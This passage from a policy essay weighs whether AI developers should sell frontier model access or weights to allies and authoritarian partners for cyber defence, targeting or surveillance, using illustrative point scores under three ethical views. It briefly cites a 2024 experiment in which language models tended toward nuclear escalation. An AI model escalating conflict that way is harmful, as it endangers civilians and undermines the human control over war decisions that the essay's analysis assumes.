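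The partner's alternatives could still change the result. If a Chinese model would do half the job, the sale's security gain and the harm from misuse both halve, leaving 25 points for the sale and 38 against. The sale comes out ahead only if the Chinese model would do more than about 93 percent of the job. That is conceivable for surveillance, because a slightly older model may read intercepted messages almost as well. But the sale would then add almost nothing to the partner's security, and the seller would mostly be comparing the 20 points for keeping the customer with the 18 points against for leakage.

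American policy towards the United Arab Emirates shows how much a government can value keeping a partner. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies, including the AI firm G42, import advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department cited the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. These security and economic reasons don't depend on democracies leading in AI.

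The Emirates had earlier accepted limits on their cooperation with China, which is some evidence that supply can keep a partner away from a rival. But *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what Washington got in return for the July change.

#### A different offer to the same customer

A supplier can also offer a safer form of access than the one requested. Suppose the NATO member asks for weights when it could have hosted access. The weights would better protect it against a sudden cut-off, a benefit worth perhaps 5 points. If its copy has a 15 percent chance of leaking and a leak would do 60 points of harm, supplying the weights adds 9 points of expected harm, which outweighs the benefit. A supporter of democratic leadership should therefore offer hosting and refuse the weights, even to a close ally.

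### The same requests under other views

In this comparison, an opponent of racing might give no value to keeping a customer from turning to China, but would still count leakage against the sale. They would also count the risk that the sale leads China to race, in which case racing would be America's best response in the critics' payoff matrices.

Suppose a Chinese decision to race would do 200 points of harm. Hosted cyber defence might raise the probability of that decision by half a percentage point, which adds 1 point of expected harm. Targeting support or a transfer of weights might raise it by 5 percentage points, which adds 10. The targeting sale then fails, with 38 points of harm against 30 of benefit. It would fail at any increase above 1 percentage point, so the opponent's decision depends almost entirely on how Beijing reacts. The opponent might approve the sale if the customer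 is fighting Russia and the system has little use against China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would probably also point to the risk of escalation. They cite a 2024 experiment in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Code review for a hospital or a NATO office carries little of this risk.

Someone who cares only about conduct in war would ignore the lead, the rival supplier and the customer's form of government. This person might refuse any sale with more than a 10 percent chance of contributing to serious violations, whatever its benefits.

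| Request | Supporter of a democratic lead | Opponent of racing | Cares only about conduct in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted cyber defence | Supply, 11 to 1 | Supply, 10 to 2 | Supply, 2% risk |
| Targeting support | Supply, 32 to 28 | Refuse, 38 to 30 | Refuse at 15% risk, supply at 8% |
| Weights for an authoritarian partner | Refuse, 58 to 30 | Refuse, 68 to 10 | Refuse if the misuse would happen in war |

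All three people would approve the cyber defence request, so a company can help NATO find flaws in its own software without first settling the argument about racing. They disagree about targeting support. Strict conditions would satisfy the person who cares about conduct and reassure the supporter of a democratic lead, but they might not satisfy the opponent of racing, because a lawful and well-supervised targeting system could alarm Beijing as much as one without those safeguards.

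The agreement to refuse the authoritarian partner is less secure. Suppose the 40 percent chance of misuse is mostly the chance that the government will spy on its own dissidents, and only 5 percent is the chance of unlawful attacks in war. The person who cares only about conduct in war would then have no objection to the sale, which suggests this view is too narrow for a general-purpose model.

This view can also support a sale that the others would rule out. If an army attacks civilians by mistake because its intelligence is poor, a reliable model might reduce those mistakes. The supplier would then have to compare how the army would probably act with and without the model, and would need evidence that the model works in combat.

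### What the comparison cannot settle

#### Uncertain probabilities

Nobody has enough cases to estimate how often allied armies misuse frontier models. If the chance of misuse in the wartime request is somewhere between 5 and 30 percent, the downsides could total anywhere from 12 to 52 points, against a benefit of 32. Setting the chance at 15 percent makes the answer look more certain without giving the supplier any more information.

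The comparison also treats each sale as a single, final decision. A supplier can start hosted access with a small trial, watch what happens and stop if necessary, so a mistaken estimate does less harm. It can't do this once it has handed over a model's weights. When the two sides of the comparison are close, a cautious supplier should therefore prefer hosted access.

#### Harms that should not be traded off

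Many people think some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. Christensen discusses a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a soldier is about to kill twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if a traveller named Jim kills one. Many people who don't judge acts only by their consequences still think Jim may do it, partly because that villager would die anyway. In a variation by Victor Tadros, the soldier plans to kill only one villager and will give Jim some jellybeans for doing it instead. It seems clearly wrong for Jim to accept, even though the villager is no worse off.

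Unlike Jim, an arms seller usually does not intend anyone's death, since the seller makes the same profit if the weapons are never used. Christensen suggests that the sale may still be exploitative, because the seller treats the victims' misfortune as a chance to gain. A supplier who agrees could rule out some uses, such as tracking dissidents, before making any comparison.

Christensen's main argument also works for people who care only about consequences. Victims may reasonably conclude from a sale that the seller does not care what happens to them, and that insult is an additional harm even if someone else would have supplied the same weapon. If a Chinese model could completely replace the American one, the partner's request has 20 points in its favour and 18 against, so counting the insult as more than 2 points against would reverse the decision.

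#### Who decides

The answer also depends on whose estimates are used. A company may add its own revenue to the benefits, and the Emirati case shows that a government may count trade and investment. The people the customer might spy on or attack usually have no say.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that treating access to frontier AI as a security matter leaves nearly everyone outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little influence over the consequences. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

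Legislatures could decide in public which uses to forbid and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, without reviewing every contract. Officials and developers would then estimate the risk each customer poses. An American law of this kind would need to protect foreigners explicitly, because they can't vote in American elections.
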